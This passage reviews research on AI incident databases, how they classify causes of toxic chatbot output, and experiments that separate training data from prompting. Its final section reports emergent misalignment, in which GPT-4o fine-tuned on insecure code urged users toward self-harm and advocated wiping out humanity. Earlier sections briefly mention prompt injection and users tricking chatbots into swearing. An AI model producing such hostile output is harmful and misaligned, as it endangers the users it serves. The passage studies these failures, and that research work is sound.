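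A harm's share of incidents can also change when the harm is as common as before. Suppose there are 100 incidents in one year, including 10 toxic chatbot replies and 20 frauds. If the number of frauds rises to 120 the next year and nothing else changes, the share of toxic replies falls from 10 to 5 percent.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories of harm, each with five severity levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten categories are based on CSET's work, and the three newer ones are child sexual exploitation and abuse, "epistemic harm" and psychological harm. The psychological harm category covers Gemini's message, which had no category in CSET's taxonomy. The initiative's *Harm Severity* page reports that harm from toxic and malicious content has become more severe over the past seven years, with fewer "negligible" ratings each year.

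However, "negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a car crash is rated negligible for toxic content. If one year's incidents are mostly car crashes and the next year's are mostly deepfakes, the proportion of negligible ratings will fall even if the deepfakes are no worse than earlier ones. The trend may be real, but showing it would require counting only incidents that involve toxic content.

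It isn't clear how accurate the labels are. On the tracker's main page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative says it has not completed a systematic validation study. On the trends page, however, it says the tool agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The supporting article has not yet appeared. Even if the claim is right, it may not mean much for toxic content, because CSET's annotators often disagreed about intangible harm. Mylius's spot checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for around 20 percent of incidents, with more frequent differences in categories that depend on interpretation.

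### Comparing incidents with the literature

The tracker uses the same codes as the MIT AI Risk Repository, so readers can compare its results with the repository's figures for published lists of risks. The table uses the 2025 figures. The incident share for fraud comes from the overview's counts, in which fraud makes up 329 of the 426 incidents with malicious actors.

| Code | Share of risks in the literature | Share of incidents |
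|---|---|---|
| Exposure to toxic content | 8% | 22% at most |
| Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | 5% | About 27% |
| Intentional | 34% | 51% |
| Pre-deployment | 13% | 2% |

The two columns count different things. An author lists hate speech as a risk once, whether it happens every day or has never happened, while journalists may report a new deepfake scam each time someone loses enough money to be newsworthy. The gap for fraud therefore doesn't prove that researchers underestimated it by a factor of five. But the gap is too large for a few coding errors to explain, and it shows that the published lists poorly predict what the database's editors receive.

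The table does not show which share is larger for toxic content. Even an exact figure would be weak evidence of how often chatbots abuse people. An insult in a private conversation reaches the database only if the user tells someone, usually by posting a screenshot, if a journalist or another submitter then takes an interest, and if an editor judges that it caused harm beyond offence. If toxic content made up 4 percent of incidents, half its share of the literature, unreported and rejected cases could account for the whole difference. The coding rules also affect the figure, since they put sexual images made to humiliate someone under fraud.

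News coverage creates other biases. In March 2023, more than 99 percent of the reports in the AI Incident Database were in English, according to Hoffmann and Frase, who think the database undercounts incidents worldwide and favours newsworthy harms. An abusive reply in Hindi is much less likely to be recorded than the same reply in English. Hoffmann and Frase also expect the database to miss problems that arise before deployment, because companies rarely publish details of development. This helps explain the 2 percent in the table. As in the repository, the timing code doesn't show what share of cases began in training.

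### Testing a security list against incidents

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks security risks in software built on language models, based mainly on the votes of security practitioners. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), who help lead the project, compared the ranking with incident data before OWASP published the 2026 edition in August. They collected 7,714 records and had three language models sort them into 20 candidate entries for the new list. Of the 6,639 records with a usable label, 2,394 (36 percent) fitted none of the 20.

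The 36 percent of records that did not fit the list mostly reflects how Lambros and Wilson gathered the records. They searched public databases of software vulnerabilities for words related to AI, which produced 6,297 of the labelled records. Only 342 were AIAAIC reports of harm. The records that did not fit included face recognition errors and biased hiring tools, which are outside the scope of a list of language model vulnerabilities. The 36 percent therefore does not estimate how many toxic chatbot incidents the list misses.

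None of the ten names on the published list refers to hateful or abusive output. "Prompt Injection" covers one way of obtaining it, through hostile instructions that change a model's behaviour. The list has no obvious place for a chatbot that insults someone who asked for help with code. This omission is reasonable for a security list, but a company that used the list as its only guide could overlook such output.

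The experts' ranking and the incident data agreed only weakly. Cohen's kappa was 0.20, with a 90 percent interval from -0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may be no better than chance. Prompt injection ranked first among the experts but twelfth in the incident data, while misinformation ranked thirteenth among the experts but second in the incident data. Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies defend against prompt injection, which leaves fewer successful attacks to report. They also think that experts rank misinformation low because the term often describes harm from an AI system rather than a weakness in one. The labels "toxic output" and "adversarial prompting" differ in the same way.

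The test also gives some idea of how well language models sort incidents. One author checked 1,200 records by hand and overrode the models' consensus on 553, or 46 percent. Many categories overlap. A political deepfake, for example, can count as misinformation, deliberate abuse of AI and a way around safety filters for video. Lambros and Wilson measured the precision of the labels only for security records, not for the AIAAIC reports, where toxic output is more likely to appear. The 46 percent figure does not carry over to the MIT tracker, which uses different categories and models, but it is a good reason to want a published validation study.

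### What the editors cannot know

Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents and found several difficulties that better editing can reduce but not remove. One is that a popular chatbot can produce similar abuse for thousands of people. A record for every reply would be unmanageable, but a single record would hide the scale. The editors address this with "variants", which are separate events that involve the same system, similar causes and similar harm.

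This works only if the editor can compare the causes. Yuanbao's obscene New Year picture came from the same chatbot as its earlier rude replies and caused similar harm, but Tencent blamed the first case on a rare error and the second on the long exchange with the user. Atherton and McGregor recommend a looser link, "related incident", when the mechanisms differ or an editor is unsure whether an event is a variant.

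Incidents can also be hard to date. The Belgian man who died by suicide had talked to a chatbot for six weeks, and no single reply clearly marks when the harm began. Paeth and colleagues describe the same problem in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the faulty parts came into use or when the harm to the families ended. The database's editors are told to use the date of the event or of the first known harm, or the date of a lawsuit or news report if necessary. They can also log a long campaign and one episode within it as two linked incidents.

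Harms that build up slowly are even harder to record. If a model describes one group of people a little less respectfully than others in millions of answers, no single answer may be worth reporting. The database accepts some incidents that affect society as a whole, such as a claim that YouTube recommended election fraud videos mainly to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues consider these the hardest to analyse and compare. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat a study of a general pattern as an issue if it identifies no particular events. The MIT severity scale rates one incident at a time and also misses harm that builds up across many. All of this makes it harder to capture the subtle stereotypes that, according to Chen and colleagues' review, have persisted while open abuse has declined.

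Causes raise a deeper problem because editors may lack the facts needed to identify them. Companies keep some facts private, such as a model's weights or the configuration of the product around it. Other facts may be lost to everyone because the company did not keep adequate logs or a customer changed the system. To establish a cause, an investigator also has to know what would have happened if the system had behaved differently, which nobody can observe. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even a law requiring companies to report incidents would leave gaps.

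They still think databases should record causes, provided the databases also record how certain each cause is. They recommend the approach of the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which marks labels as "known" or "potential" and gives supporting passages and written reasons, because experts can later upgrade or downgrade a label as evidence appears. The database's basic record has no such markers. The MIT tracker rates confidence only in its analysis of an incident as a whole, so readers cannot tell from a low rating alone whether the doubt is about what the chatbot wrote or why it wrote it.

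## Two reviews of logged incidents that disagree about the main cause

Two reviews from 2025 drew on the AI Incident Database to count the causes of harm, but disagreed about the main one. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth et al., 2025) linked 60 percent of incidents to how people used the system, while *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu et al., 2025) attributed 76 percent to flaws in the model. The main cause affects whether a company should concentrate on controlling how people use its model or on testing and repairing it.

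The two teams selected very different incidents, and this explains most of the disagreement.

### Coding 499 incidents

Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University combined the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC repository, removed duplicates and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because software selects its entries and its definition of an incident is broader. Of the systems involved, 219 produced text, 93 images, 76 video and 49 audio, while 62 produced more than one of these.

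Two of the researchers coded each incident for the medium, up to two harmed parties, up to two harms, and every failure mode that applied. They trained together on a random tenth of the data, coded the rest independently, and resolved disagreements by discussion. If a report did not make clear whether anyone was harmed, they assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, they coded the incident as if her decision had been wrong. This rule let them keep incidents that were reported in little detail, but some of the harms in their totals may never have happened.

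Their list of 41 harms in 12 categories merges DeepMind's 2023 taxonomy with the one Abercrombie and colleagues built for AIAAIC. For failure modes, they began with an existing taxonomy of engineering failures and the MIT codes for cause. The engineering taxonomy did not cover the many incidents in which people used a working system to do harm, so they added failure modes related to use, bringing the total to 14 in four groups.

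| Group | Incidents | Share of 499 | Failure modes and number of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | 22% | Problematic data collection and use (86), poor training data (25), resource demands (3) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | 24% | Hallucination (56), failure to meet contextual norms (36), weakness to adversarial prompting (19), failed guardrails (13), poor commonsense reasoning (2) |
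| Release | 9 | 2% | Unanticipated use (6), lack of transparency about what the model can do (3) |
| Use | 301 | 60% | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23), contested use (7) |

The shares add up to 108 percent because some incidents belong to more than one group. Hallucination means presenting false information as fact. A model fails to meet contextual norms when it doesn't behave as users expect, for example by producing gibberish or repeating what they write. Guardrails are safety features such as filters.

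Malicious use, in which somebody uses AI to harm others, accounts for 40 percent of incidents. The "use" group also contains 103 other incidents, including students cheating and publishers using AI images where readers expected an artist's work. Use accounts for a majority of incidents only if these are counted along with malicious uses such as fraud.

The coding rules also favour use as the main cause. Li and colleagues recorded the issue that "most proximally contributed to the harm". When a man posts a hateful paragraph that a chatbot wrote for him, his request and his post are much closer to the harm than the web pages from which the model learned such language. A coder looking for the closest cause will therefore name the training data less often than one looking for the source of the words.

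In the preprint, Li and colleagues wrote that most incidents were "caused by" use-related issues. In the published version, they changed the wording of this main finding to "associated with" and warned that the analysis is "strictly correlative" because incident reports seldom contain enough information to establish a cause. This correction is sensible and applies equally to the other failure modes.

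### Toxic content among the 499

The category "Representation & Toxicity" has 71 incidents, or 14 percent of the total. Of these, 48 involved toxic content and 12 involved stereotyping. Other categories also include related incidents. Psychological harm has 46 incidents of sexualisation and 12 of harassment, abuse or intimidation, and physical harm has one of self-harm.

Five of the failure modes are especially relevant to toxic text. One is malicious use, with 198 incidents. The other four describe how a model might produce abuse (contextual norms, poor training data, adversarial prompting and failed guardrails) and have 93 labels between them. These totals cover every kind of harm, including copyright disputes and faked voices, so they don't show that malicious users cause most toxic text.

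The article does not report how many toxicity incidents had each failure mode. A reader would have to count them in the separate dataset that Li and colleagues published. The article does list four categories in which malicious use was the most common failure mode: autonomy (mainly impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness), political and economic harm, psychological harm, and financial and business harm. Representation & Toxicity is not among them, which suggests that malicious use was not the most common failure mode in that category.

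Toxic content in the narrow sense of slurs and threats may therefore have a different main cause from the dataset as a whole. Malicious users account for many more incidents if toxic content also includes pornographic images of people who didn't know about them, because most incidents that combined psychological harm with malicious use involved such images.

### The 68 conversations in RealHarm

Giskard, a company that sells AI testing, produced RealHarm for businesses that deploy chatbots. Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and news sites, and kept 68 conversations. They applied three main conditions:

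- The system had to take in text and produce text.
- The exact conversation, or a significant part of it, had to be public and supported by credible evidence such as a screenshot.
- The failure had to be one that could harm the deployer, through damage to its reputation, legal liability or financial loss.

In one record, a user asked BlenderBot, a chatbot from Meta, "Who is a terrorist?" and it named Maria Renske Schaake, a Dutch politician and former member of the European Parliament. The record contains the conversation, a link to its source, the language, a short description of the chatbot and the type of hazard. Le Jeune and colleagues classified the false accusation only as "misinformation", though calling someone a terrorist could also be an insult.

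The record has no field for cause. Le Jeune and colleagues report only totals, attributing 76 percent of incidents to model flaws, 15 percent to intentional abuse and 9 percent to technical flaws. These percentages match 52, 10 and 6 of the 68 conversations. Readers cannot check which cause was assigned to each conversation, and reassigning five from one cause to another would change each of those two shares by about seven percentage points.

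"Model flaws" is also a very broad label. Le Jeune and colleagues use it for the inherent limitations of language models, as opposed to implementation problems and malicious attacks. It could cover abusive pretraining data, poor fine-tuning or an unlucky choice of words. Li and colleagues at least distinguish poor training data from failed guardrails, although they too had to rely on public reports.

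Both reviews have possible conflicts of interest. Giskard benefits if companies believe their models need more testing. Meta, which partly funded the study by Li and colleagues, develops models and might prefer to see users blamed. Neither fact shows that the results are wrong, and the reviews' selection rules more likely explain why they disagree.

RealHarm divides its conversations among ten types of hazard, and a conversation can have more than one.

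| Hazard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Misinformation and fabrication | False or misleading information |
| Interaction disconnect | Replies that don't fit the conversation |
| Operational disruption | Users making a chatbot depart from its instructions, for example to swear or promise free goods |
| Violence and toxicity | Encouraging violence, bullying or making hateful remarks |
| Bias and discrimination | Hate speech, stereotypes and unfair treatment |
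| Unsettling interaction | Aggressive, erratic or overly personal replies |
| Vulnerable individual misguidance | Encouraging self-harm or missing signs of danger |
| Criminal conduct | Encouraging or helping with illegal acts |
| Brand damaging conduct | Criticising the deployer or treating customers unprofessionally |
| Privacy violation | Disclosing personal or sensitive information |

Misinformation accounts for more than a third of incidents. Interaction disconnect and operational disruption come next with about 10 percent each. "Violence and toxicity" ranks below these three, so it would account for roughly seven conversations at most. Le Jeune and colleagues show its share only as a bar in a chart.

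Toxic output in the broader sense is more common than this, because at least five of the ten hazards can include it. An ethnic slur fits both bias and discrimination and violence and toxicity. Gemini's "Please die" could also be misguidance of a vulnerable person, and Yuanbao's "Get lost" looks like an unsettling interaction or brand damage. If a user tricks a chatbot into swearing, the incident counts as operational disruption, a category that includes the user's part in causing the problem. RealHarm therefore mixes harm and cause, as DeepMind's taxonomy does, but only in one category.

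### What moderation systems caught

Le Jeune and colleagues also tested whether existing safeguards would have stopped these conversations. They wrote a safe version of each by correcting the chatbot's replies, then ran all 136 conversations through ten moderation systems and three general-purpose language models. A good system would flag the 68 originals but not the 68 corrected versions.

| System | Unsafe conversations caught, of 68 | Safe conversations wrongly flagged, of 68 |
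|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (general-purpose model) | 61 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (general-purpose model) | 60 | 3 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (general-purpose model) | 51 | 2 |
| LangChain Eval | 47 | 8 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 17 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 19 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 12 |
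| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Perspective API | 7 | 0 |

The article's false positive rates are less reliable than the counts because they divide false alarms by all alarms instead of by all safe conversations. LLM Guard flagged 35 of the 68 safe conversations, or 51 percent, but the article gives its rate as 40 percent.

More than a third of the incidents involve misinformation, and Perspective scores rudeness but cannot check facts, so its low score does not mean that it misses nine out of ten toxic replies. BlenderBot's false accusation, for example, contains no swear words and names no protected group. The test shows that a company cannot rely on a toxicity filter alone to prevent embarrassment, but showing how well these systems catch abuse would require separate results for the toxic conversations.

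The scoring also helped systems that could not read a whole conversation. Le Jeune and colleagues gave these systems credit for flagging any message in an unsafe conversation, including the user's, but checked only the chatbot's messages in the safe versions. A system could therefore earn credit for flagging a hostile question while missing the harmful answer.

The general-purpose models had different advantages. They were given whole conversations and RealHarm's own list of hazards, which Le Jeune and colleagues had developed from the same incidents. GPT-4o had also drafted the safe replies that it later judged, although people edited them. Newer models have replaced all three, but the comparison still suggests that a moderator does better with the full conversation and a description of what the company wants to prevent.

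### Why one study blames users and the other blames models

The strongest explanation for the disagreement is that RealHarm includes only failures that could damage the deployer. If a chatbot insults a customer, journalists blame the company that deployed it. But if a fraudster uses the same chatbot to write scam emails, most of the blame falls on the fraudster, so RealHarm will contain few such frauds.

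Li and colleagues also find that the model's behaviour matters most when the people harmed are those closest to the product. They distinguish people and organisations that deliberately interact with a system, including its developers and deployers, from everyone else. Hallucination was the most frequent failure mode in harm to those who had interacted with the system. Malicious use and undisclosed or unwelcome use most often contributed to harm to those who had not.

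The medium also has a large effect on which cause is most common. RealHarm covers only text, while 280 of the 499 incidents that Li and colleagues reviewed involved images, video, audio or a combination. They found that malicious use was the most common failure mode in every medium except text, where hallucination was prevalent.

The published totals allow a rough estimate of the difference. Only 56 incidents in the whole dataset involved hallucination. If hallucination was the most common failure mode for text, malicious use occurred in at most 56 of the 219 text incidents (26 percent) and at least 142 of the other 280 (51 percent). Restricting the study to text could therefore lower the share of malicious use from 40 percent to about a quarter or less.

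RealHarm excludes still more misuse because it requires a published conversation. Users who get an absurd or insulting answer have good reason to post a screenshot, but those who ask a chatbot for racist propaganda have good reason to keep the request private. A journalist who finds the propaganda may never see the prompt. Li and colleagues could include such a case based on a news report, but Le Jeune and colleagues could not.

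The two studies also define misuse differently. RealHarm's "intentional abuse" includes attacks on the chatbot itself, such as prompt injection. Li and colleagues reserve "malicious use" for people who use AI to harm others, and put weakness to adversarial prompting in the development group. Suppose a customer tricks a shop's chatbot into writing a slur and posts the result for fun. Given the same facts, Le Jeune and colleagues would probably count this as intentional abuse, while Li and colleagues would count it as a development failure.

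CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* avoids this confusion by keeping the two apart. It divides intentional harm into harm by design, misuse of AI and attacks on AI systems. It divides unintentional harm into AI failures, failures of human oversight and "integration harm". The customer's trick would count as an attack and the propaganda as misuse. A study that used these headings could report both without deciding whether a successful trick is mainly the user's fault or the developer's.

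RealHarm's percentages add up to 100, which implies one cause for each incident, while Li and colleagues could record as many as applied. This difference has only a limited effect. Li and colleagues' four group totals add up to 540 for 499 incidents, so if every incident has at least one failure mode, at most 41 belong to more than one group. Even if the coders had been allowed only one group per incident and had never chosen use for those 41, use would still have 260 incidents, or 52 percent.

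### One incident under both sets of rules

A lawyer in Colorado filed a motion that cited court cases invented by ChatGPT. The court denied the motion, and the lawyer faced legal repercussions. *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a conference talk by Li and Bickersteth (2025), uses this incident to demonstrate their coding. The right-hand column applies RealHarm's published rules to the same incident.

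| Question | Li and colleagues | RealHarm's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Does the incident qualify? | Yes | Only if the conversation with ChatGPT is public |
| Who was harmed? | The lawyer and his client | OpenAI, which deploys ChatGPT |
| What was the harm? | Reputational harm and harm to human rights and civil liberties | Probably damage to reputation |
| What was the cause? | Hallucination and improper use | Probably a model flaw |
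| How do the totals change? | One more incident under development and one more under use | One more model flaw, or no change |

Li and colleagues explain that the harm in such cases occurred only because ChatGPT invented the citations and the lawyer did not check them. RealHarm assigns a single cause, which leaves out the lawyer's mistake. This may suit a deployer, which can change its model more easily than its customers' working habits, but it would be a poor basis for advice to lawyers.

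The lawyer's case is about false information, but the same comparison works for the two copies of the hateful paragraph. Li and colleagues would code the case of the man with the false accounts as malicious use that harmed a community. RealHarm would leave it out because his conversation is private. If the pupil who asked about her neighbourhood posted a screenshot, RealHarm would include her case, probably as a model flaw. Li and colleagues would probably attribute it to poor training data or a failure to meet contextual norms. Both teams would then blame the system for the pupil's copy, and they would differ about the man's case only because RealHarm left it out.

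RealHarm is more relevant to a company deciding how to test a customer service chatbot, though it has only 68 conversations, and Le Jeune and colleagues advise against treating them as a quantitative benchmark. The larger study is more useful to a legislator concerned about harm to the public. Li and colleagues recommend public education about AI, regulation of tools that create sexual images without consent, and methods for tracing and detecting synthetic content. These measures address the deepfakes that dominate their data, but would do little to stop a chatbot from insulting a pupil.

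### An earlier study found little malice

De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović, Gvirtz and Quercia reached a different result in *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2024). As Li and colleagues describe it, the study used language models to classify 639 incident reports by what harm occurred, where it originated and who suffered it. Most of the harm was not malicious, and the vast majority of incidents harmed the person directly interacting with the AI system. Li and colleagues found instead that most incidents harmed people who had not interacted with the system. Malicious use was their most common failure mode, but it accounted for less than half of incidents. Autonomy was the most common type of harm in both studies.

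Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the technology each study covered. The earlier study covered all kinds of AI, while theirs covered only generative AI, which makes it easy to fake another person's voice or image. They support this by citing *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024), which examined 35 incidents involving speech generators and found that most of the harm fell on people who had not interacted with the generator.

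This reply is plausible, but speech generators are an example that favours it. Their best-known misuse is imitating another person, so the victim is usually someone other than the user. A study of abusive chatbots might well find the opposite. Li and colleagues' own results show that causes vary greatly between text and other media, which suggests "generative AI" is too broad a category to explain the difference by itself. RealHarm covers only language models and still attributes just 15 percent of its incidents to intentional abuse, but its selection rules make it weak evidence on this point.

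The mix of incidents in the databases has also changed. Like the 2024 study, the MIT AI Incident Tracker covers all kinds of AI, but it codes about half of incidents as intentional. An increase in deepfakes could explain much of the difference between the two, which would support Li and colleagues. The AI Incident Database's (2026) review of incidents from November 2025 to January 2026 describes clusters of impersonation scams and sexual imagery made without consent, including several cases involving children at schools. Adding these incidents to Li and colleagues' count would probably increase the share of malicious use.

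Different definitions may also explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues count people as interacting with a system only if they do so directly and intentionally. This excludes a man whom the police arrest because of a faulty face recognition match, but a looser definition might include him because the system scanned his face. Applying the same definitions to the generative AI incidents in both datasets would show how much of the contrast comes from the technology.

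Later studies suggest other main causes. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1,524 reports covering 171 occupational tasks and emphasises the gap between how developers design workplace systems and what workers need. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, attributes many of them to poor organisational decisions and failures to comply with the law.

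These explanations can all be true of the same event. Suppose a company rushes out a chatbot without testing it, and the chatbot abuses a customer who asks about a refund. RealHarm's rules would classify the cause as a model flaw, Li and colleagues would probably record a failure to meet contextual norms, and a study of organisations would attribute the incident to the decision to skip the tests.

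*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) accepts the criticism that the AI Incident Database's reliance on the media limits what it can teach about implementation failures, but argues that the database can still provide other insights. News reports can show that a company withdrew its chatbot after complaints, as happened with Tay and Lee Luda, but they seldom show whether an insult came from the training data or the prompt.

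## Experiments that separate training data from prompting

Labeling the cause of a toxic reply as "training data" implies that the reply would not have appeared, or would have appeared less often, with different training data. Researchers test this by changing the training data, keeping everything else the same and comparing the results. To test "prompting" as the cause, they keep the model the same and change the prompt.

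Each version has to produce many replies, because a model picks its words partly by chance. To test its explanation of Yuanbao's obscene New Year picture, Tencent could replay the man's whole conversation 10,000 times, send only his last request another 10,000 times, and count the obscenities in each set. If the whole conversation produced far more, the label "multi-turn interactions" would be justified. Outsiders rarely have that much control over a commercial chatbot, so much of the evidence comes from smaller models that researchers train themselves.

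### Toxicity with and without a prompt

For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages, spread evenly over four ranges of Perspective toxicity score, and cut each one in half. They used the first halves as prompts for five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, to continue. About 22,000 prompts scored 0.5 or more and counted as toxic, and the other 77,000 counted as non-toxic. The models also wrote text with no prompt. These models date from 2020 or earlier, and companies have since replaced them, but later experiments still use the paper's prompts and measures.

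The researchers collected 25 outputs for each prompt and used two measures:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 outputs, averaged over all prompts. It shows how bad the worst output tends to be.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 outputs scores 0.5 or more. It shows how often a model produces something toxic when it has 25 chances.

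Toxicity probability is easy to misread as the share of outputs that are toxic. Suppose each output has a 5 percent chance of being toxic. The chance that all 25 are harmless is 0.95 multiplied by itself 25 times, so the chance of at least one toxic output is

1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.72

or about 72 percent. With 100 outputs it would be over 99 percent. In the other direction, GPT-2's toxicity probability of 48 percent for non-toxic prompts corresponds to only about 2.6 percent of single outputs, if every prompt carries the same risk. Prompts differ, so the true average is somewhat higher, but it is probably nowhere near half.

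Researchers still confuse the two quantities. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) applies both measures to newer models and describes toxicity probability as an average score. Its results contradict that description, because Google's Gemma 7B has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84 and a toxicity probability of 98 percent for toxic prompts, and an average can't be higher than the maximum. The 98 percent is probably the share of prompts with at least one toxic output, as in the original definition.

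The most informative part of the 2020 study varied both the training data and the prompt. The researchers continued training GPT-2 on roughly 150,000 web documents, using toxic documents for one version and non-toxic documents for another. The table gives each version's toxicity probability.

| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 48% | 88% |
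| After more training on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| After more training on toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

With the same prompts, the extra training changed the toxicity figures a lot, and for each model, toxic prompts gave the highest figure. But the effect of a non-toxic prompt depended on the training. Compared with no prompt, it made the original GPT-2 more toxic and the version trained on toxic text less toxic, perhaps because an ordinary opening led that version to write more ordinary text.

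More than a third of the "non-toxic" prompts must be openings of sentences that a person finished abusively, because half of the original sentences scored 0.5 or more but only 22,000 of the openings did. Some of the innocent-looking prompts that led every model to produce toxic text ended in an opening quotation mark or in words like "full of". The figures in the middle column therefore overstate how often these models would have responded abusively to an ordinary question, such as one about homework.

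CTRL-WIKI, one of the five models, is also weaker evidence than Gehman and colleagues suggest. They write that it learned only from Wikipedia, and they treat its toxic outputs as a sign that the prompt can outweigh clean data. But they also describe CTRL-WIKI as the general model CTRL with a marker for Wikipedia text in front of the prompt. CTRL was trained on plenty of other web text, so the comparison changes the context but not the training data.

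In GPT-2's training collection of about eight million documents, 4.3 percent (over 300,000) scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. At least 40,000 documents came from links shared on The_Donald, a section of Reddit that the site had restricted. An open imitation of the collection had 2.1 percent, although OpenAI had used a list of blocked Reddit sections and its imitators had not. These counts show that GPT-2's training data contained toxic text, but the experiment with continued training is better evidence that such text changes what a model writes.

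### Changing the pretraining data

Continued training starts from a model already trained on web text, so measuring the effect of the original data requires training new models from scratch, which is expensive. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each. For some, they used Perspective to remove the most toxic documents from C4, a large collection of web pages. They then tested the models on prompts from the 2020 study. The percentages are again the chance of at least one toxic output in 25.

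| Documents removed from C4 | Data left | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 84.6% |
| Those scoring above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | 71.3% |
| Those scoring above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | 55.0% |

Filtering the training data reduced toxicity, but even the model trained with the strictest filter was more toxic when given toxic prompts than the unfiltered model was when given non-toxic ones.

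The drop in toxicity is unlikely to be the result of training on less text, although the strictest filter removed 39 percent of the data. When Longpre and colleagues used a different filter that kept text resembling Wikipedia and books, they removed more than half of C4 and toxicity rose slightly. A more serious problem is that the experiments used Perspective both to filter the data and to grade the results, so any abuse it fails to recognise could have gone unnoticed at both stages.

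The opposite filter, which removed the least toxic 8 percent of documents, raised the figure for non-toxic prompts from 41.8 to 49.6 percent. This filter removed the mildest writing and added no abuse, so searching the training data for slurs could not reveal the cause.

Strictly filtering the training data also made models worse at recognising toxic text, even after fine-tuning for that task, and slightly worse at answering questions. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers give more weight to a model's ability to recognise toxicity, and reduce its toxic output later.

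Li, Chen and colleagues at Harvard tested that idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan posts rose from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance, then applied several methods of reducing toxicity. The table shows average toxicity on 3,000 prompts from the 2020 study, on a scale from 0 to 100.

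| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful, non-toxic output | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Fine-tuning on preferences between answers | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |

(Steering means changing the model's internal activity while it writes, here to push it away from toxicity.)

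Training on 4chan posts made the model much more toxic without treatment, but after any of the treatments it was less toxic than the model trained on clean data. The effect was clearest with a prompt asking for respectful output, which barely changed the toxicity of the clean-data model but nearly halved that of the 4chan model.

Li, Chen and colleagues explain this by how the models represent toxicity. A model trained on little abusive text may have no separate internal representation of abuse and may confuse it with other ideas. They trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of different parts of each model, and these classifiers were more accurate on average for a model trained on 4chan data. A model with a clearer representation of toxicity is easier to steer away from it. The benefit of adding 4chan data was greatest at about 10 percent and shrank beyond that.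 Strong steering reduced toxicity to 7.1 but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

This makes "caused by training data" ambiguous, because identifying where a slur came from doesn't establish what would have prevented it. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on the 10 percent mixture and adds the prompt asking for respect, but the chatbot still calls someone a slur it learned from 4chan. The label is true in the sense that the training data supplied the word. But it also suggests that the company should have left out 4chan, which in this experiment would have raised average toxicity from 24.8 to 31.0.

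The result comes from small models and one unusually abusive forum, so it doesn't justify adding 4chan to a commercial chatbot's training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) does offer some support, citing several other studies in which models that had seen more toxic data were better at identifying it and easier to align. The paper suggests this may be specific to toxicity because toxic text often uses ordinary words in an abusive context, so a model needs examples to tell the difference. By contrast, a model that has never read about medicine can simply learn to refuse unfamiliar words.

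Post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, can also remove most of the effect of filtering the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models trained with and without filtering of writing about AI differed at first, but that the gap largely disappeared after post-training. The study measured misaligned behaviour instead of toxicity, but a difference in a raw model is still weak evidence about the chatbot built from it.

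### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also introduce hostility that is absent from the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call "emergent misalignment". *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity.

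*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code was nearly identical in both versions, so it can't have caused the misalignment on its own. The versions differed in the apparent intention of the assistant that wrote the code. A filter looking for abusive language would not have flagged either set of examples.

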